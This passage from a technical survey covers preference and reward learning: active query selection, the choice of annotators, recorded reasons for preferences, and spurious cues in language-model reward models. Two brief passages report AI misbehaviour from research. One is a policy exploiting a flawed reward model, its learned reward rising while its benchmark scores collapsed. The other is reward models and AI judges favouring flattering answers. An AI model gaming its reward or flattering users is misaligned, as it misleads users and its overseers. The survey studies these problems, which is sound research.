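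Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, found that the pairs with the most disagreement often looked identical to people. Two clips might differ only slightly in a robot's joint positions. Hejna and Sadigh let people skip such pairs and mixed in more random ones. Mutual information doesn't fully solve this, because the learner estimates the person's uncertainty from its own reward model. If that model assigns very different rewards to two clips that look alike, the learner will wrongly treat the question as easy. Adding an "about equal" option helps, and it reduced wrong answers in Bıyık and colleagues' simulations.

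All these rules can make people wait while the computer works out the next question. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) select several questions at once, which shortens the wait and lets several people answer in parallel. Taking the highest-scoring questions would fill the batch with near-duplicates, which add less information. In the box example, asking the best question once yields 0.47 bits, and asking it twice yields 0.69 bits in total.

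Some methods choose each batch of questions with a determinantal point process, which favours varied sets. In its simplest form, two questions with scores $a$ and $b$ and similarity $s$ are drawn together with probability proportional to $a^2b^2(1-s^2)$, which is zero for duplicates. Larger batches save time but need more answers in total, because the learner chooses later questions in a batch without seeing the answers to earlier ones.

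### Whether close calls deserve more questions

Many statistical methods ask about whichever pair has the most uncertain reward difference. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* shows that this can waste answers if the aim is to predict the winner of every pair. Suppose that one reward difference lies between 1 and 5, and another between −0.5 and 0.5. The first interval is wider, but its winner is already clear. The paper's rule selects the pair with the largest value of

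$$D(z) - |\hat w \cdot z|,$$

where $z$ is the difference in features, $D(z)$ the half-width of the interval and $\hat w \cdot z$ the estimated difference in reward. The two pairs score −1 and 0.5, so the learner asks about the second.

The new rule can need far fewer answers than a method that uses only width. Suppose $d$ pairs each test a separate feature, and the reward difference is 1 in every pair except one, where it is a small $\epsilon$. The width-only method needs about $d/\epsilon^2$ answers, because it keeps asking about every pair until it has settled the hardest one. The new rule needs about $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 10,000 answers against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a related but more complex algorithm, the paper proves that the main term in the number of answers is within a constant factor of the minimum, as long as reward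 differences are bounded.

On Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, a reward trained on comparisons chosen by the rule predicted held-out choices better than rewards trained using five alternatives, including random selection. The experiment trained only a linear reward on top of a fixed language model, and the theory assumes that such a reward can describe people's choices exactly.

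This rule and mutual information can lead to opposite choices of question. Mutual information avoids near-ties because people answer them almost at random, while the new rule asks mostly about them. Asking about near-ties makes sense if the reward model must rank every pair correctly, but less so if it only has to guide a policy.

### Asking about what the demonstrations left unclear

Demonstrations can leave a learner with wrong beliefs before it asks any questions. Someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee may carefully avoid the laptop but give little attention to how close the cup comes to a person. The robot then starts with a wrong belief about that distance and uses its first questions to correct it. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) correct the belief before the first question.

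The researchers sort the features into three groups. A variance-based test from their earlier work detects which features the demonstrations taught poorly. To find irrelevant features, they ask the language model GPT-5.2 ten times whether each feature matters for the task and take the majority answer. They then approximate the belief from the demonstrations by a Gaussian distribution and edit that Gaussian block by block. Precision is the inverse of variance, so a precision of zero means the belief is flat.

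| Group | Example | Mean weight | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well taught | Distance to the laptop | Kept from the demonstrations | Kept from the demonstrations |
| Unclear | Distance to the person | 0 | 0 |
| Irrelevant | Distance to an apple | 0 | $c\,\tau$ |

Here $\tau$ is the median precision of the well-taught features and $c$ is the share of the ten answers that called the feature irrelevant. The third block also removes spurious cues, since any weight the demonstrations gave to the apple came from a chance correlation. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the unclear features, so the unmodified mutual-information rule selects questions about them.

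The robot also tells the person which feature it is unsure about and asks them to focus on it. The learner interprets the answer accordingly:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_l \beta_l\, w_l\, \Delta\phi_l\Big),$$

where $\Delta\phi_l$ is the difference in feature $l$, and $\beta_l$ is zero for every feature outside the unclear group.

Merker and colleagues simulated two scenes in which a robot arm carries a utensil or a cup of coffee over a cluttered table. Each scene had four relevant features and four distractors, and the simulated teacher left one or two relevant features unclear. This gave 20 configurations, each run with five random seeds. They scored each method by the true reward of its 20 highest-ranked movements. After 5 questions, the edited belief scored 13.0% higher than standard active learning from the same demonstrations, and after 10 it scored 11.3% higher. The largest gain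 was 30.8%, after 4 questions in one configuration.

Editing only the irrelevant block gave a smaller gain, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from discarding misleading beliefs about relevant features. When the test wrongly flagged a well-taught feature as unclear, the learner threw away good information and started out worse.

Directing attention had mixed effects in simulation. When one feature was unclear, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined. The length of the weight vector is limited, so as the weight on the unclear feature grew, the others shrank. The answers couldn't correct this because they contained no information about how to balance that feature against the rest.

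**The user study.** Twelve people each tried all four combinations of standard or edited belief, with or without the explanation. In each combination they answered 10 questions about a task where the distance to the laptop was unclear and 10 about one where the distance to the person was. Both changes improved the learned reward:

| Effect on the learned reward | $F(1,11)$ | $p$ | Partial $\eta^2$ |
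|---|---|---|---|
| Edited belief | 126.68 | < 0.001 | 0.920 |
| Explanation | 71.92 | < 0.001 | 0.867 |
| Extra effect of combining them | 15.33 | 0.002 | 0.582 |

Partial $\eta^2$ is the share of otherwise unexplained variation that the factor accounts for. The two changes helped about equally on their own, and combining them worked best.

People found questions with an explanation easier to answer ($p = 0.002$) and better understood the questions' purpose ($p = 0.026$). Their workload on a 100-point scale fell from 24.7 to 17.6 with the standard belief and from 25.1 to 17.2 with the edited one. They didn't feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn ($p = 0.113$), and when ranking the four combinations, they didn't significantly prefer any of them ($p = 0.231$). One participant was unsure how much weight to give the named feature relative to the others, the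 same balancing problem as in the simulations.

The study didn't test the whole method on people. A simulated teacher supplied the demonstrations, and the robot received the correct grouping of features instead of having to detect it. The experimenters also told participants the four goals and measured success against their own reward formula. The results therefore show that people can answer targeted questions well, but not how often the robot would target the right feature after a real person's demonstrations.

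### Using rankings to reduce reward confusion

Chen and colleagues tested query selection on data that deliberately included spurious cues. Their benchmark, Confusing Minigrid, has six small grid tasks. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and calms when it stops. In good runs the agent stops at the goal, so calm water predicts success, but the agent can calm the water by stopping anywhere. In the other three, the goal can be identified by its position or by an object's colour in 90% of training cases, but not in testing. At most a tenth of the recorded runs have low rewards, so few runs contradict these correlations.

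Their method, IMPEC, combines uncertainty with transitivity: if a person prefers A to B and B to C, the learner can infer that they prefer A to C. It works as follows:

1. Train a reward model that represents uncertainty about its own weights on some random comparisons.
2. Pick the run whose place in a ranked list would reveal most about those weights.
3. Find its place by asking the person to compare it with a few runs already in the list.
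4. Add the comparisons that follow from its place, retrain, and repeat from step 2.

A full ranking of 30 distinct runs implies the results of 435 comparisons, but a good sorting procedure needs only about 110 answers to produce it. The table shows the average true reward of the final policies over five runs. Each method had a budget of 300 answers, or 600 for Lava-Position and Go to Door.

| Task | Random pairs | IMPEC | Mutual information on pairs | Volume removal |
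|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 12.90 | 18.13 | 7.33 | 14.66 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | 7.17 | 11.78 | 5.34 | 4.06 |
| Lava | 8.70 | 17.65 | 13.33 | 9.75 |
| Lava-Position | 3.51 | 7.21 | 3.60 | 4.66 |
| Fetch | 10.60 | 11.52 | 9.93 | 10.80 |
| Go to Door | 1.58 | 1.67 | 1.55 | 1.68 |

The averages mostly reflect how often a reward model learned the spurious goal. The evidence for IMPEC is modest. Compared with random pairs, its $p$-value was 0.01 on Lava-Position and 0.08 to 0.10 on the first three tasks, and there was no clear difference on the last two. In a separate test with 25 runs per method, IMPEC failed twice, while random pairs and mutual information without the ranking each failed six times, so choosing uncertain pairs was not enough by itself.

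Random comparisons needed 1,500 answers, five times IMPEC's total budget, to become as reliable as IMPEC. However, if one wrong answer puts a run in the wrong half of the ranked list, many of the inferred comparisons will be wrong too. Chen and colleagues kept the error rate low and list sensitivity to noise as a limitation.

### Starting from other tasks

Hejna and Sadigh reduce the number of questions by reusing comparisons from earlier tasks. Data about opening windows and drawers, for instance, may help a robot learn what counts as opening a door. They look for starting parameters $\psi$ from which a small amount of training produces a good reward model for each earlier task:

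$$\min_\psi \sum_i L_i\big(\psi - \alpha \nabla L_i(\psi)\big).$$

$L_i$ is the usual loss on comparisons from task $i$ and $\alpha$ is the step size. Whenever new answers arrive, the learner retrains from $\psi$ on all the answers for the new task. Continuing to train the previous reward model worked less well.

After pre-training on 10 simulated manipulation tasks, the method solved almost all of six new tasks with a twentieth of the answers used by PEBBLE, an earlier method that had needed 25,000 answers to learn to open a drawer. Simulated judges gave these answers, and the twentyfold reduction doesn't count the labels used in pre-training. Choosing pairs by disagreement improved results on some tasks, especially opening the drawer, but made no difference on others, so most of the gain came from pre-training.

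The smaller budget made it practical to use real people, who could train the robot with around a hundred answers or fewer. In the manipulation tasks, they also found the questions easier than PEBBLE's, probably because the pre-trained reward led the robot to interact with objects early, which made its behaviours easier to tell apart.

Pre-training can also mislead the learner. In one task, a robot trained with PEBBLE closed a door by slamming its arm into it, while the pre-trained reward encouraged grasping the handle first. Hejna and Sadigh expect training from scratch to work better for a task very different from the earlier ones. A spurious cue shared by all the earlier tasks could also carry over to the new one.

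### When selection fails

Every selection rule looks for disagreement among the rewards that the learner can represent. Suppose that the robot's software records the colour of a box but not its size. After the person chooses large red boxes several times, every plausible reward gives red a positive weight and predicts that the person will choose a small red box over a large blue one. The question about those two boxes therefore scores close to zero, and the learner may never ask it, although the answer would expose the mistake. With random selection, the learner would eventually ask it but would still need a new feature to use the answer. Merker and colleagues' method has the same limit, since it can only sort features already on its list.

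Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated such mismatches for moral choices, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney. In some cases the simulated person followed a decision tree while the learner fitted a linear reward, and in others the two used different features. When the mismatch was large, active learning did no better than random questions. It did as badly as random questions, or worse, when there were many features and preferences changed drastically partway through, because the learner had chosen its earlier questions to suit the old preferences.

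A single wrong answer can also permanently eliminate the true reward if a method discards every reward inconsistent with an answer. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) finds earlier active methods highly vulnerable to false labels. A Bayesian learner that allows for errors is safer, because one wrong answer makes the true reward less probable without ruling it out. In Keswani and colleagues' simulations, Bayesian selection still outperformed random questions when people made more errors on close choices.

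For language models, the benefit of active selection is uncertain. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested it on models with up to 7 billion parameters, trained by direct preference optimisation with AI judges comparing fresh answers. Active selection didn't consistently raise the share of answers that the judges preferred, and each round took about 20 times as long as with random pairs. It did prevent some collapses in benchmark accuracy. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness with random pairs, its average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 9.6 or 12.4 points, depending on the judge, with large variation between runs. With active selection, it changed by less than half a point.

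The study tested only one selection method, which picks prompts with varied answers and then the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. The model already predicts the winner of those pairs confidently, so the result provides little evidence about mutual information.

### Choosing whom to ask

The learner may also be able to choose who answers. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, note that annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time in earlier projects, even though the reward models treated all answers as coming from one person. They give each teacher a cost and a reliability $\beta$. A teacher prefers A to B with probability $\sigma(\beta\,\Delta r)$, where $\Delta r$ is the true reward of A minus that of B.

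The most reliable teacher isn't always the most informative. Suppose the learner knows that A is better than B, but not whether the difference is 1 or 3. A teacher with $\beta = 50$ picks A practically every time in both cases, so the learner gets almost no information from the answer. A teacher with $\beta = 1$ picks A 73% of the time if the difference is 1 and 95% if it is 3, so the answer provides 0.07 bits of information. Too much noise removes almost all of this advantage. One of the noisy teachers in the paper's example has $\beta = 0.01$, and its answer would provide only about 0.00002 bits.

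At each step, Freedman and colleagues' algorithm either queries a teacher it selects or acts on what it has learned. In a simulated task of recommending conferences to a student, it earned more reward and learned the student's interests more accurately when it could select the teacher than when it was given a random one. With random teachers, it typically failed to identify the best conference. The method assumes that all teachers want the same thing and differ only in reliability and cost. If they disagree about what is good, the choice of teacher also affects whose preferences the system learns.

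## Recording the reasons behind preferences

Even a well-chosen comparison shows only which option the person preferred. To separate size from colour in the box example, the learner needs another comparison, and sometimes nobody can construct one. A developer can instead ask the person why they chose that option. Naming one of seven features carries up to $\log_2 7 \approx 2.8$ bits of information, while the choice itself carries at most 1 bit.

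### Naming the feature that decided

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, taught a simulated car people's preferred driving style. After each choice between two drives, the person also named the feature most responsible for it. The seven options included speed, distance to other cars and position in the lane. The learner assumes that people name feature $f$ with probability

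$$P(f) = \frac{e^{\beta w_f|\Delta\phi_f|}}{\sum_i e^{\beta w_i|\Delta\phi_i|}},$$

where $w_f$ is the feature's weight, $\Delta\phi_f$ its difference between the two drives, and $\beta$ the person's reliability. People are therefore likely to name a feature that matters to them and differs between the options.

In the box example with $\beta = 1$, a person with weights (2, 0) for size and colour would answer "size" with probability $e^2/(e^2+1) = 0.88$, and one with weights (0, 2) would do so with probability 0.12. The answer "size" is therefore 7.4 times as likely under the first set of weights. A choice between a large blue box and a small red one would provide the same amount of evidence, but asking for the reason doesn't require finding such a pair.

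Ten students answered 20 questions with the feature part and 20 without. In new traffic situations, they preferred the car trained with feature answers 74% of the time. This comparison overstates the effort saved, because each question with a feature part requires two answers.

In a small pilot, people also chose more consistently when they had to name a feature. The estimated reliability of their choices was 5.65, compared with 1.6 for plain comparisons. For two drives whose rewards differ by 0.5, that means people would pick the better one 94% of the time instead of 69%. Part of this improvement may have come from the algorithm, which selected pairs that differed in only a few features and so were easier to compare.

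The algorithm learned more from simulated users who could answer "I don't know" about the feature than from users who had to guess. But it learned much worse when it chose questions by predicting these answers. Basu and colleagues suspect that predicting the answers interacts badly with volume removal, the rule they used to select questions.

### What people leave out

A reason also provides information about the features it doesn't mention. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) treats unmentioned features as irrelevant and swaps their values between the two options. If someone chooses a large red box over a small blue one "because it's bigger", the learner adds a second comparison in which a large blue box beats a small red one.

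If $m$ unmentioned features differ between the options, there are $2^m - 1$ possible swaps. The main task was to judge mushrooms with six features, so one answer can produce up to 31 extra comparisons if the person names one feature, 7 if they name three, and none if they name all six.

Peng and colleagues combine this with a question about each feature, such as whether the person prefers the colour of mushroom A or B. The training loss is

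$$L = (1-\beta)\,L_{\text{whole}} + \beta\,L_{\text{features}},$$

where both terms are Bradley-Terry losses and $\beta$ is now the weight on the feature answers, which they set to 0.5. This requires a reward that is a sum of separate rewards for each feature.

The experiments tested rewards that depended on one, three or all six features. In each case, the combined method learned an accurate reward from fewer examples than plain comparisons did. The advantage was largest when only one feature mattered, as expected, since that case allows the most swaps. When all six features matter, a complete reason leaves no irrelevant features to swap, so the gain has to come from the answers about individual features.

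The method also beat plain comparisons in a flight-booking task with eight features. People had described their preferences in their own words, and GPT-4 turned descriptions such as "american or delta prefered" into lists of relevant features.

In a study with 36 people, 12 for each type of question, participants found feature-by-feature questions harder, slower and more frustrating than plain comparisons. Those who also wrote a description reported no significant extra difficulty or frustration and took no significant extra time. This is odd, because they had more to do. With groups of 12, it is also weak evidence that descriptions add no difficulty, frustration or time. Participants worked from reward formulas that the researchers gave them, so the study shows that people can report reasons they already know, but not that they know the reasons behind their own preferences.

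Swapping creates training data based on what the person didn't mention, so if they also care about colour but don't say so, one incomplete reason can produce many wrong comparisons. Peng and colleagues limit this risk by swapping only the values that appear in the pair, so they don't assume that an unmentioned feature is irrelevant everywhere.

### Projecting behaviour onto a reason

Both methods need a list of features that people can understand. Hwang and colleagues avoid this with ReCouPLe, which accepts reasons as ordinary sentences:

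1. A fixed language model converts the task description and the reason into vectors, $\theta$ and $\psi$.
2. A trainable network converts each recorded behaviour into a vector $\phi$. The reward is $\phi\cdot\theta$.
3. The method splits $\phi$ into a part that points along the reason and a remainder:

$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_\perp = \phi - \phi_\parallel.$$

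4. Each part has its own reward, $r_\parallel = \phi_\parallel\cdot\theta$ and $r_\perp = \phi_\perp\cdot\theta$.
5. The Bradley-Terry loss uses only $r_\parallel$, so the part aligned with the reason has to explain the choice.
6. A further loss restricts the remainder. The "equal" version penalises the squared difference in $r_\perp$ between the two options. The "smaller" version only pushes the difference in $r_\perp$ below the difference in $r_\parallel$, and adds the ordinary loss on the total reward.

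Suppose $\theta = (1, 0)$ and the reason "the cube is larger" has the vector $\psi = (1, 1)$. Someone prefers a run with a large red cube to one with a small blue cube. The network places the small blue run at $(0, 0)$, where its reward is 0, and the large red run at $(2, -1)$. Then $\phi\cdot\psi = 1$ and $\|\psi\|^2 = 2$, so the aligned part is $(0.5, 0.5)$ and the remainder is $(1.5, -1.5)$. The table compares this with a network that places the large red run at $(2, 2)$.

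| Vector of the large red run | $r_\parallel$ | $r_\perp$ | Ordinary loss | Loss on $r_\parallel$ | "Equal" penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 2.25 |
| (2, 2) | 2 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0 |

The total reward is 2 in both rows, so ordinary training can't distinguish them. ReCouPLe favours the second, where the stated reason explains the whole preference.

Another penalty applies if $r_\parallel$ makes up more than a set share of the reward, so that the remainder can still represent other parts of the task. If the limit is 40%, the second row exceeds it. The network can fix this by adding $(3, -3)$ to both runs, which raises $r_\perp$ to 3 for each. The share then falls to $2/(2+3) = 0.4$, while the difference between the runs stays the same.

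The network can't learn what "larger" looks like from the projection alone. If every larger cube were red, the network could compute the aligned part from colour and still have a low loss. Hwang and colleagues avoid this by training on several tasks at once. The larger cube is red when the robot has to pick it up or pull it, and blue when it has to push or place it. All tasks share the same reason, so a single rule about size fits them all, whereas a network that relied on colour would need opposite rules for different tasks.

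### The colour-swap tests

Hwang and colleagues swapped the colours at test time. For the picking task, the table shows how often each reward model gave the run with the larger cube a higher score. The state input lists each cube's size, colour and position as numbers.

| Input | Training tasks | Plain model, picking only | Plain model, all tasks | Reasons, "equal" | Reasons, "smaller" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
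| Images | 2 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.707 | 0.433 |
| Images | 4 | 0.167 | 0.533 | 0.960 | 0.960 |
| State | 2 | 0.540 | 0.600 | 0.820 | 0.633 |
| State | 4 | 0.540 | 0.707 | 0.773 | 0.600 |

An accuracy of 0.167 is far below chance, so the plain model had mostly learned to score by colour. Training on four tasks with image input helped even without reasons, as one would expect if contrasts between tasks account for part of the improvement. Reasons didn't always help. When the robot had to pull the cube, the plain model trained on all four tasks with state input scored 0.907, and the "equal" version scored 0.860.

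Without the restriction on the remainder, average accuracy in the two-task state experiment fell from 0.872 to 0.726, barely above the plain model's 0.71. The "equal" version worked best in that experiment because size was the only reason for every choice. In another test, where choices had several reasons and the background colour was the spurious cue, the "smaller" version did better, with 0.793 on a pushing task against 0.713 for the "equal" version and 0.367 for the plain model.

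Reasons helped even when most comparisons lacked them. With reasons for only a quarter of the pairs, the "equal" version scored 0.783 on picking with state input. The plain model trained on both tasks scored 0.600. That is a fairer baseline than the 0.540 Hwang and colleagues use, which comes from a plain model trained only on picking.

All these tests were simulated, and a program generated every preference and reason. In the main cube experiments, the reason was always that the cube was larger, which was always true. Using sixteen paraphrases per task didn't hurt performance, but Hwang and colleagues report no test with false or incomplete reasons.

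### Reasons for language-model answers

Preferences between texts rarely come with a short list of features, so developers usually record reasons as text. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), reward models learned spurious cues such as formatting when the data mixed pairs with opposite preferences. Stating the criterion behind each preference helped the developers avoid such conflicts.

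*Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales* (Just, Jin and colleagues, 2024) trained language models to explain each preference as well as to follow it. It added a term to the direct preference optimisation loss that rewards the model for assigning the explanation a high probability. On one dataset, ordinary training needed about 9,000 comparisons to produce a model that beat the starting model in 60% of cases, while training with explanations needed 3,000. The model trained with explanations also gave answers that were, on average, less than a fifth as long.

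Language models wrote these reasons after seeing which answer was preferred, so they may not match the annotators' own. The content of the reasons still mattered, because with GPT-4o as judge, a model trained on reasons shuffled between examples won less than 1% of comparisons against one trained on the correct reasons. A model trained on reasons with the opposite meaning won 10%.

A generative reward model writes an assessment before it gives its verdict, so a developer can check both. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines spurious correctness as the share of correct verdicts whose reasoning doesn't match a reference explanation. In the paper's example, a user is upset about a failed presentation. The reward model correctly prefers the kinder answer, but the reason it gives is that the answer has bullet points.

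Lai and colleagues compared two reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, which had almost the same accuracy on the HelpSteer3 benchmark (74.7% and 74.1%). Spurious correctness was 59.0% for RRM-32B and 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. When they trained the same policy against each model, the learned reward rose in both cases, but the policy's benchmark scores collapsed with RRM-32B and kept improving with Qwen3-14B. This is the pattern of reward misidentification, which the accuracy scores did not reveal.

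R-Align changes the reward model's training so that a correct verdict earns the usual reward of 1 only if another language model also judges that the reasoning matches the reference. The last column of the table shows the average score over eight benchmarks of a policy trained against each reward model. The policy scored 53.9 before this training.

| Reward model | Verdict accuracy (%) | Spurious correctness (%) | Policy score |
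|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no further training | 72.9 | 45.8 | 58.1 |
| 8B, trained on verdicts | 72.9 | 44.6 | 57.6 |
| 8B, R-Align | 73.1 | 34.6 | 59.7 |
| 14B, no further training | 74.1 | 40.0 | 59.1 |
| 14B, trained on verdicts | 75.5 | 46.9 | 59.4 |
| 14B, R-Align | 76.3 | 29.2 | 61.7 |

Training the 14B model on verdicts alone raised both its accuracy and its spurious correctness. R-Align produced the policy with the highest average score at both model sizes, though it did not lead on every benchmark. With the 8B model, the policy's score for following precise instructions fell from 32.0 to 26.9.

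Across the reward models tested, the share of cases with both a correct verdict and sound reasoning had a correlation of 0.947 with the policy score on HelpSteer3, compared with 0.366 for verdict accuracy alone. However, the higher figure comes from only a handful of related models, two of which had been trained to improve that share.

The references have weaknesses too. Google's Gemini-3-Pro wrote them for two of the three benchmarks, working only from the winning label. The same model judged whether each model's reasoning matched the references, and its own reasoning had the lowest spurious correctness of any model tested. Human annotators largely agreed with its judgements, but they checked only 53 cases. A reward model may also give a valid reason that the reference lacks.

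*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares models' reasons for their preferences with reasons that people wrote. It splits each human explanation into separate points and counts how many of them appear among a model's five main reasons. The best of 19 recent models recovered only about 40%. In one example, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both picked the same winner as the human expert. o3 pointed out that the losing answer exceeded the limit and never named the game, while o3-mini praised the winner's emojis and layout.

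Wang and colleagues then trained a reward model that scored higher for a correct verdict when its reasons better matched the human ones. It beat a model trained on verdicts alone by 3% and 7% on two benchmarks, and a policy trained against it improved by 7% in creative writing. This training raised the model's recovery of human reasons to 37%, whereas training on verdicts alone lowered recovery to 25%. Human explanations can therefore improve a reward model even when it reproduces only a minority of their points.

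### Whether people know their reasons

All these methods assume that the reason a person states is what caused their preference. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which shoppers judged four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None mentioned position, and they explained their choice by differences in quality that didn't exist.

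Wu looked for a similar effect in people comparing AI answers. Fifty participants each compared 20 pairs. After four of their choices, the page that asked for a reason presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. In 91% of these 200 cases, participants didn't notice. One participant chose an explanation of how the planet Venus became associated with Lucifer, but after the swap praised the rejected answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, as "specific and accurate". Reasons given after an unnoticed swap were as long as reasons for actual choices and took as long to write, so a developer can't use length or timing to filter them out.

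The experiment made swaps hard to notice, since the page showed only one answer, without its original label. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, so many pairs may also have been close in quality. Some participants gave reasons that fitted their original choice even though they hadn't reported the swap. The result shows that people can sincerely justify a choice they didn't make, but it doesn't show that their reasons for real choices are usually false. A developer can reduce the risk by keeping both answers visible while people explain their choice.

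*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) found much better self-knowledge. Participants made 100 choices between homes or films described by nine attributes, then estimated how much weight they had given each attribute. The correlation between these estimates and the weights inferred from their choices averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Participants were also more accurate than observers who had seen all their choices, which suggests they weren't just inferring the weights from their own behaviour.

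These results are compatible because the tasks differ. Morris and colleagues listed the attributes and asked about a long series of similar choices, a setup similar to the driving study's. Wu's participants had to find the relevant qualities in unfamiliar text and explain individual choices. The evidence therefore supports feature lists more strongly than free-text reasons for preferring one AI answer to another.

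Sometimes there may be no stable preference to explain. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that annotators often construct their answers on the spot, especially on questions about values. They expect preferences to be more stable when one answer is clearly better. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators from the data they studied, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. This shows that the verdicts depend on who is included, though it doesn't prove that the remaining labels are more valid.

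Recorded reasons can also show that annotators understood a question differently, which consistency checks miss if each annotator applies their own meaning consistently. For example, one may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend fixing the question in such cases, instead of treating the disagreement as a difference in values.

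### When a reason is worth its cost

The experiments of Hwang and colleagues allow a rough calculation, assuming that comparing two short clips takes 4 seconds and giving a brief reason takes another 15. The table shows human time per task and accuracy after the colour swap, with state input and two training tasks, for the plain model trained on both tasks and the "equal" version of ReCouPLe.

| Comparisons | Reasons | Human time | Picking | Placing |
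|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 63 minutes | 0.733 | 0.747 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 67 minutes | 0.600 | 0.820 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 129 minutes | 0.783 | 0.940 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 133 minutes | 0.693 | 0.767 |

With about an hour of human time, recording reasons helps on one task and hurts on the other. With two hours, recording reasons for a quarter of the pairs works better on both tasks than collecting twice as many comparisons without reasons. Real reasons would probably help less, because some would be wrong. In simulations by Basu and colleagues, the benefit of feature answers shrank towards zero as the answers became random.

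For language models, recording reasons adds proportionally less time. If an annotator needs two minutes to read two long answers, a 15-second reason adds an eighth to the time. Wang and colleagues also cite evidence that having to give a reason makes annotators more careful. Machine-written reasons and rubrics take even less annotator time, but they can't show why a particular person preferred an answer.

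A developer can check some reasons with an intervention, such as one more comparison with the colours of the boxes swapped. This is harder with text. Removing the jargon from a medical answer, for example, may also remove some of its content, so a changed preference wouldn't show whether the jargon or the content had mattered.

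## Removing spurious cues from language-model reward models

Researchers can also test whether a language-model reward model relies on a suspected cue by intervening on that cue. Annotators' written reasons and faults in released models, such as excessive flattery, can suggest which cues to test. Another language model usually has to rewrite the text to change the cue.

### Testing reward models with rewritten answers

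Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five cues: length, list format, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They used 100 questions for each cue and proceeded as follows:

1. A language model rewrites an answer to add the cue, for example by turning a sentence about the benefits of exercise into a numbered list.
2. The language model rewrites the result to remove the cue again.
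3. The reward model scores both rewritten versions.
4. Three people compare the same two versions, and the majority decides.

The second rewrite is needed because rewriting introduces artifacts of its own, which would distort a comparison between a rewritten text and the original answer. Comparing two rewritten texts largely cancels out these artifacts.

Let $\Delta r_i$ be the reward of the version with the cue minus that of the version without it, and let $h_i$ be 1 if most people preferred the version with the cue and 0 otherwise. The two measures are

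$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\Delta r_i > 0], \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big|\,\mathbb{1}[\Delta r_i > 0] - h_i\,\big|.$$

Skew is how often the model prefers the version with the cue, and miscalibration is how often it disagrees with the human majority. Skew alone isn't enough to judge a model, because it doesn't measure whether the model and people make the same choices. The models preferred lists 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists too, and list format had the lowest miscalibration of the five cues, at about 15%. The models chose flattering answers about as often as people did, but often not the same ones, so their miscalibration for flattery was 40.6%.

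Averaged over the five cues, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. For jargon and vagueness, the rate exceeded 50%. Some of the disagreement is noise, because the paired answers are similar and only three people judged each pair. If each person picks the generally preferred version 70% of the time, a majority of three will pick the other one 22% of the time, so even a perfect reward model would disagree with the majority in 22% of cases.

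Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three general-purpose language models as judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models chose the flattering answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. This matters for developers who use AI judges to label preferences or check a policy.

The reward models turned slight tendencies in their training data into strong preferences. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, annotators chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer contained it, and the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one contained a list. On the rewritten pairs, the average correlation between a cue and the choice was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people.

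To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs where neither answer had the cue, had GPT-4o add the cue to the rejected answer, and kept the original label. They then trained the reward models further on a mix of these pairs and ordinary ones. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. Miscalibration fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The original models hadn't favoured lists more than people did, and had favoured flattery slightly less, so training them to avoid both was an overcorrection.

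### Why more of the same data may not help

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, explain how a cue can keep its influence even with unlimited data. They analyse direct preference optimisation with a linear reward, again a logistic regression on the feature differences $\Delta\phi$ between the chosen and the rejected answer. If the predicted reward differences are small, the logistic function is close to a straight line, $\sigma(z) \approx \tfrac12 + \tfrac z4$. Setting the average gradient to zero then gives

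$$\Sigma w = 2\mu, \qquad \mu = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi], \quad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^{\top}],$$

where $w$ are the learned weights. The number of comparisons doesn't appear.

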